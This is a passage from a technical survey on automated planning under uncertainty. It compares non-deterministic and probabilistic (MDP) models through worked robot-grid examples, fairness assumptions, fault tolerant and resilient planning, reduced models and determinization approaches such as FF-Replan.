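Every move from an inner corner can end in an outer cell. From a, a move right may drift up into the top row, a move down may drift into the left column, and moves up and left aim directly at outer cells. The same holds for c, u and w by symmetry. Since Tumato needs a plan for every valid state, it finds no policy for this grid.

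Outer cells count as states too, because something might push the robot into one. Only the middle cell on each side has a move that is certain to bring the robot back inside. The other 12 outer cells and the four inner corners, 16 of the 25 cells in all, have no permitted move.

Vermaelen and Holvoet get a policy by adding assumptions that exclude such cells from the valid states, and they warn that the policy is complete only together with these assumptions. The policy might be to move right from S and m, down from b and up from v. None of these moves can end in an outer cell. But the robot may drift to c or w when it moves from m to D, so the modeller's assumption that it is never there contradicts the list of effects.

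*Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) calls a policy *closed* if every course of events from the start leads to a goal state or to a state that the policy covers. The grid policy is not closed, because the robot may go from S to m to c, where it has no instructions.

No other policy avoids the corners. Every move from m may end in either of two corners, so a policy that avoids the corners must also avoid m. The only permitted moves from S, b and v may all end in m, so the policy must avoid these cells too, which leaves only D. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) studies tasks of this type, in which a policy must avoid bad states for as long as it runs. A robot that could stand still could avoid the corners by never leaving S, but it would never reach D.

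Excluding the corners therefore weakens the guarantee from "the robot never enters an outer cell" to "the robot never enters an outer cell unless it drifts into a corner first". The non-deterministic model cannot represent how often that happens.

### The grid with a drift probability

Now suppose that each of the two drifts has probability p, so a move ends where it should with probability 1 − 2p. The robot fails if it enters an outer cell before reaching D. Write F for the lowest possible probability of failure from a given cell. From m, the best move is to the right, which reaches D unless the robot drifts to c or w. From c, the best move is down, which may reach D, drift back to m or drift into an outer cell:

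```
F(m) = 2p · F(c)
F(c) = p + p · F(m)
```

Substituting the second equation into the first gives F(m) = 2p² / (1 − 2p²). From S the best move is to the right, and from b it is down:

```
F(S) = (1 − 2p) · F(m) + 2p · F(b)
F(b) = (1 − 2p) · F(m) + p · F(S)
```

(By symmetry, F(v) equals F(b) and F(w) equals F(c).) Solving for the start cell gives

```
F(S) = 2p² · (1 − 4p²) / (1 − 2p²)²
```

The fraction after 2p² is almost exactly 1 for small p, so the robot fails with probability of about 2p². To fail, it must drift twice, first from m into a corner, with probability 2p, and then from the corner into an outer cell, with probability p. No policy does better as long as p is below one half, because every move from m ends in a corner with probability 2p, and every move from a corner, like every move from S except the one to the right, ends outside with probability at least p.

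With p = 0.05, the robot fails on 0.5 per cent of its trips, or one in 200. With p = 0.005, it fails on 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. A robot that makes 100 trips a day would leave the safe area every other day in the first case and about twice a year in the second. The robot's owner would probably reject the first failure rate and accept the second. The non-deterministic model yields no policy in either case.

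The MDP also shows how bad the assumption about the corners is. Under the same policy, the robot enters a corner on just under 10 per cent of its trips when p is 0.05, and on 1 per cent when p is 0.005. An engineer could perhaps defend the assumption when p is 0.005, but would struggle to defend it when p is 0.05.

These results depend little on where a drifting robot ends up. If it slips sideways into a neighbouring cell without moving forward, the inner cells have the same permitted moves and the corners still have none. The lowest failure probabilities become 0.61 per cent and 0.0051 per cent.

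They depend much more on p, and on the assumption that drifts are independent. If the engineers estimate p at 0.05 and it is really 0.07, the failure rate is 0.98 per cent, nearly twice the forecast. The forecast can be further off if drifts are dependent. Suppose the robot turns to face the way it drives. To fail by way of c, it has to drift to its own left on the move from m and again on the move down from c, and to fail by way of w, it has to drift to its own right twice. If a worn wheel makes the robot repeat a drift to the same side half the time, it fails on about 5 per cent of its trips instead of 0.5, even though p is still 0.05 for a move that follows a straight one. The non-deterministic model avoids this error because it doesn't forecast how often the robot fails.

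An MDP planner that had to keep the probability of failure at exactly zero would find no policy for the grid either, because 2p² is positive for every positive p. The MDP is more useful here because a planner can also use it to compute the lowest achievable probability of failure.

### Guarantees that depend only on the support

The same policies have zero risk in both models because, in any model with finitely many states, a policy reaches the goal with probability 1 exactly when it is a strong cyclic plan, whatever positive probabilities the outcomes have.

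Suppose first that the policy is not a strong cyclic plan. Then, under this policy, the robot can get from the start to some state s from which it can no longer reach the goal. It can get to s in finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the product δ of these probabilities is positive. The robot therefore fails with probability at least δ, and its chance of success is below 1.

Now suppose that the policy is a strong cyclic plan and that the robot can visit n states under it. From each of these states some path leads to the goal, and the shortest such path has fewer than n steps because it never visits a state twice. Let r be the smallest positive transition probability that occurs under the policy. From wherever it is, the robot then reaches the goal within n steps with probability of at least rⁿ. The chance that it is still on its way after k · n steps is at most

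```
(1 − rⁿ)^k
```

which tends to zero as k grows. So the robot reaches the goal with probability 1. The value of r affects how long this takes, but not whether it happens.

*Qualitative Numeric Planning* (2019) calls the relation between the two kinds of policy well known, and *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) traces the underlying fact to 1986 work on program verification. Because of this relation, an engineer who only wants to know whether the robot is certain to arrive eventually gains nothing by measuring probabilities.

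The proof needs a smallest positive probability, which may not exist. Suppose a gripper wears out, so that its first try succeeds with probability 1/4, its second with 1/9, its third with 1/16 and so on. Each try has a positive chance of success, but the robot still fails forever with probability one half. The probabilities in this example change over time, which an MDP does not allow.

When a system has infinitely many states, the likelihoods of outcomes can also affect whether success is certain. *Topological Fairness in Continuous-State Systems* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a point that starts at 0 on a line and moves at each step by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.5. Its target is the stretch from 0.5 to 2. If all amounts are equally likely, the point moves 0.2 to the right on average and is certain to reach the target, which is too wide to jump over. If amounts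 near −0.1 are so common that the average step is to the left, the point may wander off and never reach the target, even though the possible steps are the same. A planner can divide the line into finitely many cells, but a proof that success is certain then holds for the cells and not necessarily for the line.

Whether a policy is safe also depends only on which outcomes have positive probability. If some sequence of these outcomes leads from the start to an unsafe state under the policy, that sequence has a positive probability, so the robot has a positive probability of entering an unsafe state. Otherwise, the robot never enters one, whether the run is finite or infinite.

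An MDP with the right support can therefore give the same hard guarantee as a non-deterministic model. The error that breaks the guarantee in both models is a missing outcome. MDPs are more likely to have this error if their builders take the probabilities from logs, because an outcome that has not happened yet has a frequency of zero.

### Questions that need numbers

Three common questions depend on the probabilities: how long the robot will take, how likely it is to succeed when failure is possible, and how much risk is worth taking to save time or money.

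As with the gripper and the fork, a step that succeeds with probability q takes 1/q tries on average, so a three-step detour that always succeeds is faster on average when q is below one third. Without probabilities, a planner can only compare the best and worst cases, which do not change with q. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), which adds costs to non-deterministic models, uses a symbol instead of a number for the worst case of a plan with a loop.

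Even when q is known, average time is only one way to compare repeating the step with taking the detour. At q = 1/3 the two take equally long on average, but repeating the step succeeds within three tries 70 per cent of the time. Someone who only cares about being no slower than the detour more than half the time would repeat the step as long as q is above about 0.21. Someone with a strict deadline of three steps would take the detour at any q below 1 and so wouldn't need to measure q, which is why strong plans appeal to people with deadlines.

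The grid is an example of the second question, since the robot cannot avoid the risk of failure. In such cases, a planner without probabilities can still compute a *best-effort* strategy, as in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023). One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against, and at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. The paper's example is a robot that builds an arch out of blocks while a person may move the blocks. The person can always take the arch apart, so the robot has no strong plan, but a best-effort strategy finishes the arch if the person lets it. *FONDANT* (2026) presents a newer planner for the same task and notes that best-effort policies always exist, unlike strong and strong cyclic ones.

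On the grid, however, the best-effort criterion rules out very little. Instead of taking the route through m, the robot could follow the edge, going up to a, right to b and c, and then down to D. If it drifts into m, it heads right from there. Each move along the edge may take it into an outer cell. With p = 0.05, the edge route fails on 17.7 per cent of trips, against 0.5 per cent for the route through m. Both routes are nevertheless best-effort strategies, because from every cell where the robot might find itself, some sequence of outcomes still leads to D, and no strategy can guarantee more than that. Neither route dominates the other, because drifts might spoil only the moves that one of them uses. Choosing between them requires some information about likelihood, but here it is enough to know that drifts are rare.

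In *Strong Probabilistic Planning*, Pereira, de Barros and Cozman describe a six-state model in which one action reaches the goal in a single step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently. A standard MDP planner chooses this action even though a strong plan exists. They conclude that such a planner is unsuitable where failure is unacceptable.

Their conclusion depends on how the planner scores a policy. Reaching the goal after n steps earns γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that makes faster plans score higher. They set γ to 0.9. The risky action, which reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9, is then worth 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81, while a strong plan that always takes four steps is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With γ = 0.97, the risky action is worth 0.873 and the strong plan 0.885, so the planner would choose the strong plan. It accepted a 10 per cent risk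 of failure because a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the score sharply with each extra step. An MDP planner that maximises the chance of success first and considers speed second would choose a strong or strong cyclic plan whenever one exists.

Pereira and colleagues also show the opposite weakness. In the same model, six strong policies have the same worst case of four steps. One of them always takes four steps and another may finish in two, but a planner without probabilities has no basis for choosing between them. Their method combines the two models by keeping only the actions that belong to a strong plan with the shortest worst case, then using the probabilities to choose among those actions. This works well if a strong plan exists, but the grid has none, so the method would find nothing there.

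Where some risk is unavoidable, the right choice can depend on a threshold, as it did with the penalty for a dropped part. Suppose the grid robot can stop in a corner and call for help, which costs 100 euros, while a fall down the stairs costs 10,000 euros. It should call for help if p is above about 0.01 and move on if p is lower.

### Why a list of outcomes is not a uniform distribution

Treating all listed outcomes as equally likely, to get these answers without data, makes a strong claim about the world, and that claim changes with how the list is worded. Sardiña's slides describe the transitions of a non-deterministic model as "not weighted by probabilities", which is easy to misread as "weighted equally".

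Suppose a pick-up either succeeds or leaves the part on the shelf. With equal weights, each outcome has probability 1/2, so the robot needs two tries on average, and repeating the pick-up is better than taking a three-step detour that is certain to work. Suppose a colleague then divides the failure into three kinds: the gripper closes too early, closes too late or slips. With four equally weighted outcomes, success has probability 1/4, so the robot needs four tries on average and the detour is better, even though the gripper hasn't changed. This revision has no effect in the non-deterministic model, because all three failures lead to the same next state and a set contains each state only once.

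On the grid, equal weights can make the failure rate far too high. A move has three outcomes, so equal weights mean p = 1/3, and the formula for F(S) gives a failure rate of 10/49, or about 20 per cent. That is 40 times the rate for p = 0.05 and about 4,000 times the rate for p = 0.005. Equal weights also conflict with the modeller's knowledge that a drift is less likely than the intended move.

Pereira and colleagues relate the two models to a distinction from economics. A probabilistic model describes measurable uncertainty, or *risk*, while a non-deterministic model describes unmeasurable uncertainty, called *Knightian uncertainty* after the economist Frank Knight. On this view, an unweighted list of outcomes stands for every distribution that gives a positive probability to each outcome on the list and to no others. A planner that works from the list should only draw conclusions that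 hold for all of these distributions.

Equal weights are safe for questions that depend only on which outcomes are possible. To check whether a policy is a strong cyclic plan, one can give every outcome the same weight and use an MDP solver to test whether the policy succeeds with probability 1. Any other positive weights would give the same answer. The expected time from the same calculation does depend on the weights, so it is unreliable when the true probabilities are unknown.

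### Goals that extend over time

So far the goal has been to reach a state. Robots can also have *temporally extended goals*, which concern the order of events, such as "visit the shelf twice in a row" or "never enter the lift after the alarm". Aminof and colleagues show that the definition of fairness matters for such goals.

*State-action fairness* is the assumption that if an action is tried again and again in the same state, each of its possible outcomes eventually occurs. *Stochastic fairness* is the assumption that outcomes occur at random with fixed positive probabilities, which nobody needs to know. Under stochastic fairness, a policy has to succeed with probability 1.

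The counterexample has three positions in a row: left, middle and right. The robot has only one action, which moves it from either end to the middle, and from the middle to the left or the right. It starts on the left, and its goal is to be on the left at some point and again two steps later. With random outcomes it is certain to succeed, because each time it leaves the left end it has the same positive chance of coming straight back, and it can try as many times as it needs.

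But suppose that the outcomes alternate, so that the robot goes left, middle, right, middle, left and so on. From the middle it goes to each side infinitely often, so this run satisfies state-action fairness. Yet the robot never returns to the left two steps after leaving it. Similarly, a mechanical switch that sends parts alternately to two belts never sends two in a row to the same belt. State-action fairness ensures that each single outcome recurs, whereas stochastic fairness also ensures that every possible finite sequence of outcomes recurs, provided that the robot keeps getting the chance to begin it.

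The difference has caused errors in published work. A common way to plan for an extended goal is to add a memory of past events to the state, which turns the goal into one of reaching certain states. In the example, "in the middle, coming from the left" and "in the middle, coming from the right" become two separate states. In the alternating run, the robot always goes right from the first state and left from the second. Each outcome recurs in the original model, but some possible outcomes never occur in the enlarged one. A planner that assumes state-action fairness in the enlarged model therefore excludes the run as unfair and wrongly accepts the policy. Aminof and colleagues found this error in three published algorithms. All three are correct for stochastic fairness, because random outcomes do not depend on the added memory.

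They state that, for goals of reaching a state, the two notions agree for every policy with a finite memory. This holds for policies without memory, the kind in the proof above, but extending their example suggests an exception for policies with memory. Suppose the robot has another action on the left that takes it to an exit, which is the goal, and the policy uses this action only if the robot was also on the left two steps earlier. With random outcomes, the robot reaches the exit with probability 1. In the alternating run it never does, although that run is still fair in the state-action sense. Their proof has a gap because it treats a run that is fair for the robot's states as if it were also fair for combinations of state and memory. The gap matters little in practice, because a robot that can reach a state with probability 1 can always do so with a policy that has no memory, such as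 taking the exit at once in this example.

Extended goals do not create a new need for measured probabilities because, as Aminof and colleagues note, whether a policy achieves such a goal with probability 1 still depends only on which outcomes have nonzero probability, at least in a finite model. The modeller has to decide whether outcomes are random or merely keep recurring. Gripper slips on clean, similar parts are probably close to random. Queues, traffic lights and other machines often follow a pattern, so it is safer to assume only that their outcomes keep recurring. Planning is harder under this weaker assumption, called state-action fairness. The correct algorithm that Aminof and colleagues give for it treats planning as a game against the environment, and its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the goal's description.

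## Plans that survive a fixed number of failures

In the previous section, the best-effort criterion did not distinguish between two routes across the grid, but knowing that drifts are rare was enough to choose one. Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004), in *Fault Tolerant Planning*, base a planning method on this kind of rough knowledge. They divide the results of each action into a likely *primary effect* and *secondary effects*, which are unlikely failures. The planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal as long as at most n failures, or *faults*, occur during a run.

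They plan for a limited number of failures because most real actions do the same thing nearly every time and only occasionally fail, yet hardly any action is certain to succeed. A strong plan has to cope with every combination of failures, so many problems have no strong plan. They compare their plans to a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both. Tumato's nominal and alternative effects divide outcomes in a similar way, but Tumato doesn't limit the number of failures.

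### A fault counter in the state

The planner keeps track of the limit by adding a fault counter f to the state. The counter starts at 0 and never exceeds n. If action a has the primary effect s′ and a secondary effect s″ in state s, the enlarged model contains these transitions:

```
(s, f)  →  (s′, f)          always possible
(s, f)  →  (s″, f + 1)      possible only if f < n
```

An *n-fault tolerant plan* is a strong plan for the enlarged model. In that model, actions have only their primary effects once the counter reaches n. The plan therefore reaches the goal in a bounded number of steps if at most n faults occur, but it is not guaranteed to do so if more occur.

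Every n-fault tolerant plan is also a weak plan, because it reaches the goal when nothing fails. Every strong plan is n-fault tolerant for any n. Jensen and colleagues add that n-fault tolerant plans are less restrictive than strong cyclic ones, which is true of plans that can finish through primary effects alone. An exception is a robot tugging at a jammed drawer that usually stays shut and only occasionally springs open. Tugging until the drawer opens is a strong cyclic plan, but it relies on a secondary effect, so in a run without faults the robot tugs forever.

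On the nine inner cells of the grid, the robot again has to get from S to D:

```
a  b  c
S  m  D
u  v  w
```

If the robot's drifts to the cells diagonally ahead are secondary effects, the route through m is 1-fault tolerant. A drift from S leads to b or v, a drift from m leads to c or w, and from all four cells the robot can still reach D if it doesn't drift again. The route along the edge, through a, b and c, isn't 1-fault tolerant, because one drift on the first move can take the robot outside. When each drift has a probability of 5 per cent, counting faults thus leads to the route that fails on 0.5 per cent of trips instead of 17.7 per cent. No plan for this grid is 2-fault tolerant, because one drift can take the robot from m into a corner and a second can take it outside.

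### A normal plan and a recovery plan

Any algorithm that finds strong plans can solve the enlarged model. For the case n = 1, Jensen and colleagues also wrote a specialised algorithm, 1-FTP, which builds two plans side by side. The machine follows the *normal plan* until a fault occurs and the *recovery plan* afterwards. The algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. Collect the actions whose primary effect leads to a state that the normal plan already covers. At first this is only the goal.
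2. Add to the normal plan those actions whose secondary effects all lead to states that the recovery plan covers.
3. If no action passes this test, extend the recovery plan backwards by one step, on the assumption that no further fault occurs, and repeat step 2. If the recovery plan cannot grow any further, no 1-fault tolerant plan exists.
4. Return to step 1 until the normal plan covers the start.

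On the grid, the algorithm needs two rounds:

| Round | Added to the recovery plan | Added to the normal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m: right; c: down; w: up | m: right |
| 2 | S: right; b: down or right; v: up or right | S: right; b: down; v: up |

In the first round, three moves have D as their primary effect: right from m, down from c and up from w. None passes the test, because all three can drift to other cells and the recovery plan covers only D so far. The algorithm therefore adds all three to the recovery plan, since each reaches D if nothing else goes wrong. The move from m now passes, because its drifts lead to c and w, which the recovery plan now covers. The moves from c and w still fail, because they can drift outside. The second round reaches S in the same way. The normal plan is the policy from the previous section, and the recovery plan adds the instructions for c and w that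 the policy lacked.

1-FTP extends the recovery plan only when necessary, which can make the worst case longer. Jensen and colleagues give an example with two routes of three steps each. On the first, the last step may fail and leave the machine one step from the goal, so the worst case takes four steps. On the second, the first step may fail and leave it two steps from the goal, so the worst case takes three. 1-FTP returns the first route because that route needs a shorter recovery plan.

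### A spacecraft, a power network and a steel plant

Jensen and colleagues compared 1-FTP with the ordinary strong-planning algorithm on several models of real systems. Their model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft originally contained four kinds of error, but they could keep only two because the electrical system had too little redundancy to recover from the others. Another model dealt with restoring supply in a power network. On these two models and an artificial power plant, 1-FTP took roughly half as long as the ordinary algorithm.

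The third real system was the SIDMAR steel plant in Ghent, Belgium, where ladles carry molten iron from machine to machine. The task was to cast two ladles of steel. Machines 1 and 4 give the same treatment, as do machines 2 and 5, but machine 3 has no duplicate. A ladle that fails to move stays where it is and may move later, but a failed treatment permanently breaks the machine.

Such a breakdown takes the plant to a state far from the normal route. This is a problem for planners that guide their search with an estimate of distance, because they mostly explore states close to that route. Jensen and colleagues tried four algorithms, with a 500-second limit per problem. Only 1-GFTP, a guided version of 1-FTP that handles recovery separately, performed well. On this model the unguided 1-FTP was no faster than the ordinary algorithm, so keeping the recovery plan small does not always save time.

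The steel plant model assumes that machine 3 never fails. If it could break down permanently, no 1-fault tolerant plan would exist for steel that needs its treatment. The spacecraft model likewise omits two errors because no backup exists. In both cases, a 1-fault tolerant plan covers only the faults included in the model. Jensen and colleagues point out that fault tolerant plans exist only where a system has redundancy, so when a planner finds none, engineers learn that the design has a weak spot.

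### What the choice of n assumes

An engineer who chooses n makes a judgement about probability, even though the model contains no probabilities. Suppose that a plan has 50 actions, which fail independently with probability q each. The probability of more than one failure is

```
1 − (1 − q)^50 − 50 · q · (1 − q)^49
```

With q = 1 per cent, this is about 9 per cent. With q = 0.1 per cent, it is about 0.1 per cent. The same calculation for other limits gives:

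| Failure rate per action | No failures | More than 1 | More than 2 | More than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 0.12% | 0.002% | below 0.0001% |

If two runs in a thousand without a guarantee are acceptable, n = 1 is therefore enough at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent requires n = 3. A run without a guarantee may still succeed, because the machine may happen to recover from an extra fault, so the percentages of such runs are not the plan's failure rates. They also leave out the actions that recovery adds to a run.

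This judgement takes much less data than estimating a calibrated probability, because the engineer only has to know the failure rate to within a factor of ten or so. A thousand logged actions would contain about ten failures at a rate of 1% and about one at 0.1%, so the logs would usually be enough to distinguish the two rates.

It is harder to check that failures are independent. Contaminated fuel can stop both engines of an aircraft, and a worn gripper can drop one part after another. If q is 0.1 per cent but one failure in ten has a cause that soon produces another, more than one failure occurs in about 0.6 per cent of runs, five times the figure in the table. Someone using logs of single actions will miss this unless they check whether failures come in groups.

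The counter also treats all faults alike, whether they happen once in 20 actions or once in a million. *Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) lets an effect count as two or more faults, which a modeller could use to record orders of magnitude. If a fault with a probability of about 1 in 10 counts as one, 1 in 100 as two and 1 in 1,000 as three, then a limit of three covers every combination of faults whose joint probability is at least about 1 in 1,000. The planner still works without exact probabilities, but the model now includes the rough estimates behind the limit.

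### Why a limit makes planning easier

Domshlak also analyzed how hard it is to find such plans. Deciding whether a strong plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. With a limit on faults and at most one primary effect per action, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the description. Classical planning, in which every action has one certain effect, is among the hardest problems in that class.

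Only one run is free of faults. The algorithm follows this run and checks each possible fault along the way by calling itself with fewer faults allowed. It never has more than n of these calls open at once, so it needs little memory. In a plan with 50 actions, each with one possible fault, a single fault can occur in 50 places. Without a limit on the number of faults, there are up to 2^50 possible combinations, more than a quadrillion.

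Allowing even two primary effects per action removes this advantage, because the number of runs without faults can then double at every step. The problem becomes EXPTIME-hard again. A coin toss or a customer's choice of payment method has more than one primary effect, so limiting the number of faults does little to simplify problems with many such actions.

Domshlak uses a robot that may get flat tyres to show how plans change with n. The robot has to drive from x1 to x5, and it can pick up one spare tyre at x2 and another at x3. It may get a flat on any road except those from x1 to x2 and x3. For n = 0, it drives through x3 and x4 without stopping. For n = 1, it picks up the spare at x3 on the way. For n = 2, it first makes a detour to x2 and back, so that it sets out from x3 with two spares. The robot makes this detour on every trip, so a needlessly high n slows it down even when nothing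 goes wrong.

Domshlak then generated 30 larger tasks of this type on grids with ten spare tyres. Only one has a strong plan, and strong cyclic plans don't help because a robot with a flat tyre and no spare is stuck. He translated the fault tolerant problem into a classical one in which the planner deals with the branches of a plan one after another. For n = 1, a classical planner took less than 30 seconds on each of the 30 tasks to find a plan or prove that none exists. A non-deterministic planner did this for only eight tasks, with a limit of ten minutes each.

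Domshlak proved that if an n-fault tolerant plan exists and every action has a primary effect, then there is also an n-fault tolerant plan that doesn't require the robot to count its faults. One way to build it is to use, in each state, the action that the original plan prescribes there for the lowest fault count at which the robot can reach that state. That action is safe for the largest number of further faults, so it is also safe when fewer can follow. The robot may be slower, because it prepares for faults that the limit has already ruled out.

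### Exceptional outcomes inside an MDP

Limiting the number of faults can also speed up planning when all the probabilities are known. In *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty*, Pineda, Lu and colleagues (2013) found that adding possible errors to an MDP slowed a standard planner considerably, because many more states became reachable. They therefore planned for a bounded number of faults. *Planning Under Uncertainty Using Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2014) generalizes this method.

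A *reduced model* divides the outcomes of each action into one or more primary outcomes and the remaining *exceptional outcomes*. Primary outcomes can occur any number of times in a run, but the planner considers at most k exceptional ones. It uses the true probabilities until the k-th exception, then drops the exceptional outcomes and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1. If k exceptions occur during operation, the machine plans again and starts a new count.

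For the part-fetching robot whose shelf has no rim, suppose that a grip (probability 0.90) and a miss (0.08) are primary outcomes and a drop (0.02) is exceptional. With k = 0, the planner ignores drops and predicts that the gripper will always succeed eventually. With k = 1, it computes the correct success rate of 97.8 per cent. A higher k gives the same result because the first drop ends the run.

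Pineda and Zilberstein (2019), in *Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models*, measured the effect of k on a simulated racing car that sometimes slips and has to finish in as few moves as possible. The track had 34,897 states and three alternative finish lines. They gave each action one primary outcome. With k = 0, which means planning with a single outcome per action, the car needed 19 to 35 per cent more moves on average than under the best policy. With k = 1 it needed at most 4 per cent more, and planning was still over 50 times faster than with the full model. With k = 3 it needed less than 1 per cent more, but for one finish line planning took longer than with the full model.

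The primary outcome need not be the likely or the intended one. The 2014 experiments included a car on a triangular road map that gets a flat tyre on 40 per cent of its moves and can find spares only in some places. With k = 0 and "no flat" as the primary outcome, the car reached its destination in 60 of 100 runs on the smallest map and in none from the fifth map on. When the planner assumed a flat on every move, the car kept to roads with spares and arrived in all 100 runs on each of the ten maps. Assuming the bad outcome works poorly on the racetrack, however. Pineda and Zilberstein found no simple rule for choosing the primary outcome.

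In a reduced model, k limits computation, whereas n in a fault tolerant plan is an assumption about how many faults will occur. An engineer who knows the outcome probabilities can check whether k is high enough by calculating the expected cost of the resulting behaviour, including replanning. Pineda and Zilberstein calculate this cost exactly, but doing so requires a solution for every state, so they choose the primary outcomes on a small problem and use them on larger ones. An engineer who doesn't know the probabilities has no comparable way to check n.

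### When a failed action stays failed

If every fault leaves the state unchanged and the robot can retry failed actions, any plan that works without faults is n-fault tolerant for every n. The robot repeats each action until it succeeds, which takes at most n repeats in total. Planning for up to n faults therefore differs from planning for none only if faults change the state, as breakdowns in the steel plant do, or if the robot may not retry.

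In 2023, Aineto, Gaudenzi and colleagues, in *Action-Failure Resilient Planning*, ruled out retries altogether. In their model a failed action has no effect, and the machine may not use it again on the way to the goal. They define how many failures a state can withstand as follows:

```
A goal state is k-resilient for every k.
Any other state s is
  0-resilient   if some plan leads from s to the goal;
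  k-resilient   (k ≥ 1) if there is an action a such that
                  the state after a is k-resilient, and
                  s is (k − 1)-resilient without action a.
```

A *k-resilient plan* passes only through k-resilient states before it reaches the goal. In one example, a traveller wants to get from town A to town G. From town D, they can reach G by car, by train, or by driving to town F and taking a train from there. Even if the direct car and train journeys both fail, the third way remains, so D is 2-resilient. The train is the only way out of F, so F is 0-resilient and a 2-resilient plan must avoid F.

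Their planner, ResPlan, repeatedly calls a classical planner to look for such alternatives. Aineto and colleagues tested it on 136 problems, with a limit of half an hour for each. It found plans for 85 problems with k = 1, 41 with k = 2, 21 with k = 3 and 9 with k = 4. MyND, a non-deterministic planner that worked on a translated version of the problems, found plans for 19, 3, 0 and 0 respectively, but was somewhat better at proving that no plan exists. ResPlan found plans for three or four failures only in the 30 problems that the researchers had designed with plenty of redundancy. The other 106 problems came from planning competitions.

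The stated justification for the limit is that travellers do not encounter many car accidents or closed petrol stations on one trip. This is again a judgement about probability, and it is sensible for accidents in different places but less so for petrol stations during a fuel shortage.

The ban on retries is too cautious for many robots. When the shelf has a rim, the part-fetching robot can repeat a missed pick-up in 10 seconds, and the retry succeeds nine times in ten. But if the gripper is its only tool, the definition still makes the starting state 0-resilient, as if one miss could ruin the task. The ban is also not cautious enough in another respect, because it removes only the action that failed. Picking up part 1 and picking up part 2 are separate actions, so if the gripper breaks while holding part 1, the planner may still rely on it for part 2 unless the modeller adds the gripper's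 state to the model.

### Actions with a fixed but unknown effect

A failure can also last because the action never worked. In *Planning with Uncertain Action Models*, Percassi, Saetti and Scala (2026) study actions that have several possible effects, only one of which is real. The planner does not know which one, but the robot sees it the first time it performs the action, and the effect is the same every time after that. Their examples are a train that may be on strike and a door that may need a key. A plan has to reach the goal whichever effects turn out to be real.

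Fairness fails for such actions, as it did for the broken power button, so a strong cyclic plan that relies on retrying may run forever. Percassi and colleagues had to write new problems to test their method because the existing ones for non-deterministic planners had only strong cyclic solutions and so became unsolvable.

Fixed effects can also make a problem easier. Suppose a robot's motor wires may be swapped, so that the command "forward" either always drives it forward or always drives it backward. The robot has to reach a point d steps ahead in a long corridor. It gives the command once and observes the result. If it moves backward, it turns round and keeps giving the same command, arriving after a total of d + 3 actions. In an ordinary non-deterministic model, the direction can change with every command, so no number of actions guarantees that the robot will arrive.

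Each action's outcome can be unexpected only once, so the planner needs no limit on faults and the engineer need not estimate how likely they are. Percassi and colleagues proved that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning, even though just ten actions with two possible effects each allow 1,024 versions of the model.

A plan that works for every version may not exist, so Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, give each version a probability and look for a plan that works in the most probable ones. Their example is a gripper with a suspected internal defect. If the defect is real, the gripper can never lift a heavy ball; otherwise it always can. They contrast this with a gripper that fails at random, where trying again raises the chance of success.

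Nguyen and colleagues define the *robustness* of a plan as the total probability of the versions of the model in which it reaches the goal. For example, suppose a two-action plan fails only if the first action has an unmet requirement and the second does not achieve the goal by itself. If each condition has probability 0.5, the plan's robustness is 1 − 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75. If the modeller instead gives the first action's requirement a probability of 0.9, the robustness is 1 − 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.55. These probabilities describe the modeller's uncertainty about the model, so they cannot be taken directly from a record of how often actions fail on one machine. If the modeller gives no probability, the method uses 0.5, which has the same weakness as treating all listed outcomes as equally likely.

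Real failures are often a mixture of the two kinds. Suppose the gripper can never hold 1 part in 100, and misses each of the others by chance in 9 per cent of tries. After one miss, the probability that the part is impossible to hold is 10 per cent. After two misses it is 55 per cent, and after three it is 93 per cent. Another try takes 10 seconds and using the fork takes 30, so the robot minimizes its average time by trying the gripper up to three times before using the fork. If only 1 part in 1,000 is impossible to hold, it should try up to four times, so a tenfold error in this estimate changes the plan by only one try.

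A separate limit on failures for each action leads to this behaviour, while unlimited retries and a complete ban do not. Domshlak suggests such limits as an alternative to one limit for the whole run, and notes that planning remains in PSPACE, although his translation into classical planning no longer applies.

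## Experiments with planners that drop the probabilities

The fault tolerant planners in the previous section prepare for a few failures before the machine starts. A planner can also prepare for none and plan again after every unexpected outcome. FF-Replan, which works this way, won the first international competition for probabilistic planners in 2004, although most of the other entries were MDP solvers. Its developers called this success surprising because the method has obvious weaknesses (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007, *FF-Replan*).

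### How FF-Replan works

A *determinization* replaces an uncertain action with one or more actions that each have a single certain outcome. FF-Replan determinizes the problem and passes it to FF, a fast classical planner. It calls FF again whenever the machine reaches a state that the plan did not predict.

Yoon and colleagues tried two determinizations. The *single-outcome determinization* keeps only the most probable outcome of each action, so the part-fetching robot's pick-up always grips the part. The *all-outcomes determinization* splits the pick-up into three actions, one that grips the part, one that misses it and one that drops it. FF can use any of the three in its plan, which amounts to choosing the outcome. The all-outcomes version ignores the probabilities, and the single-outcome version uses them only to find the most probable outcome.

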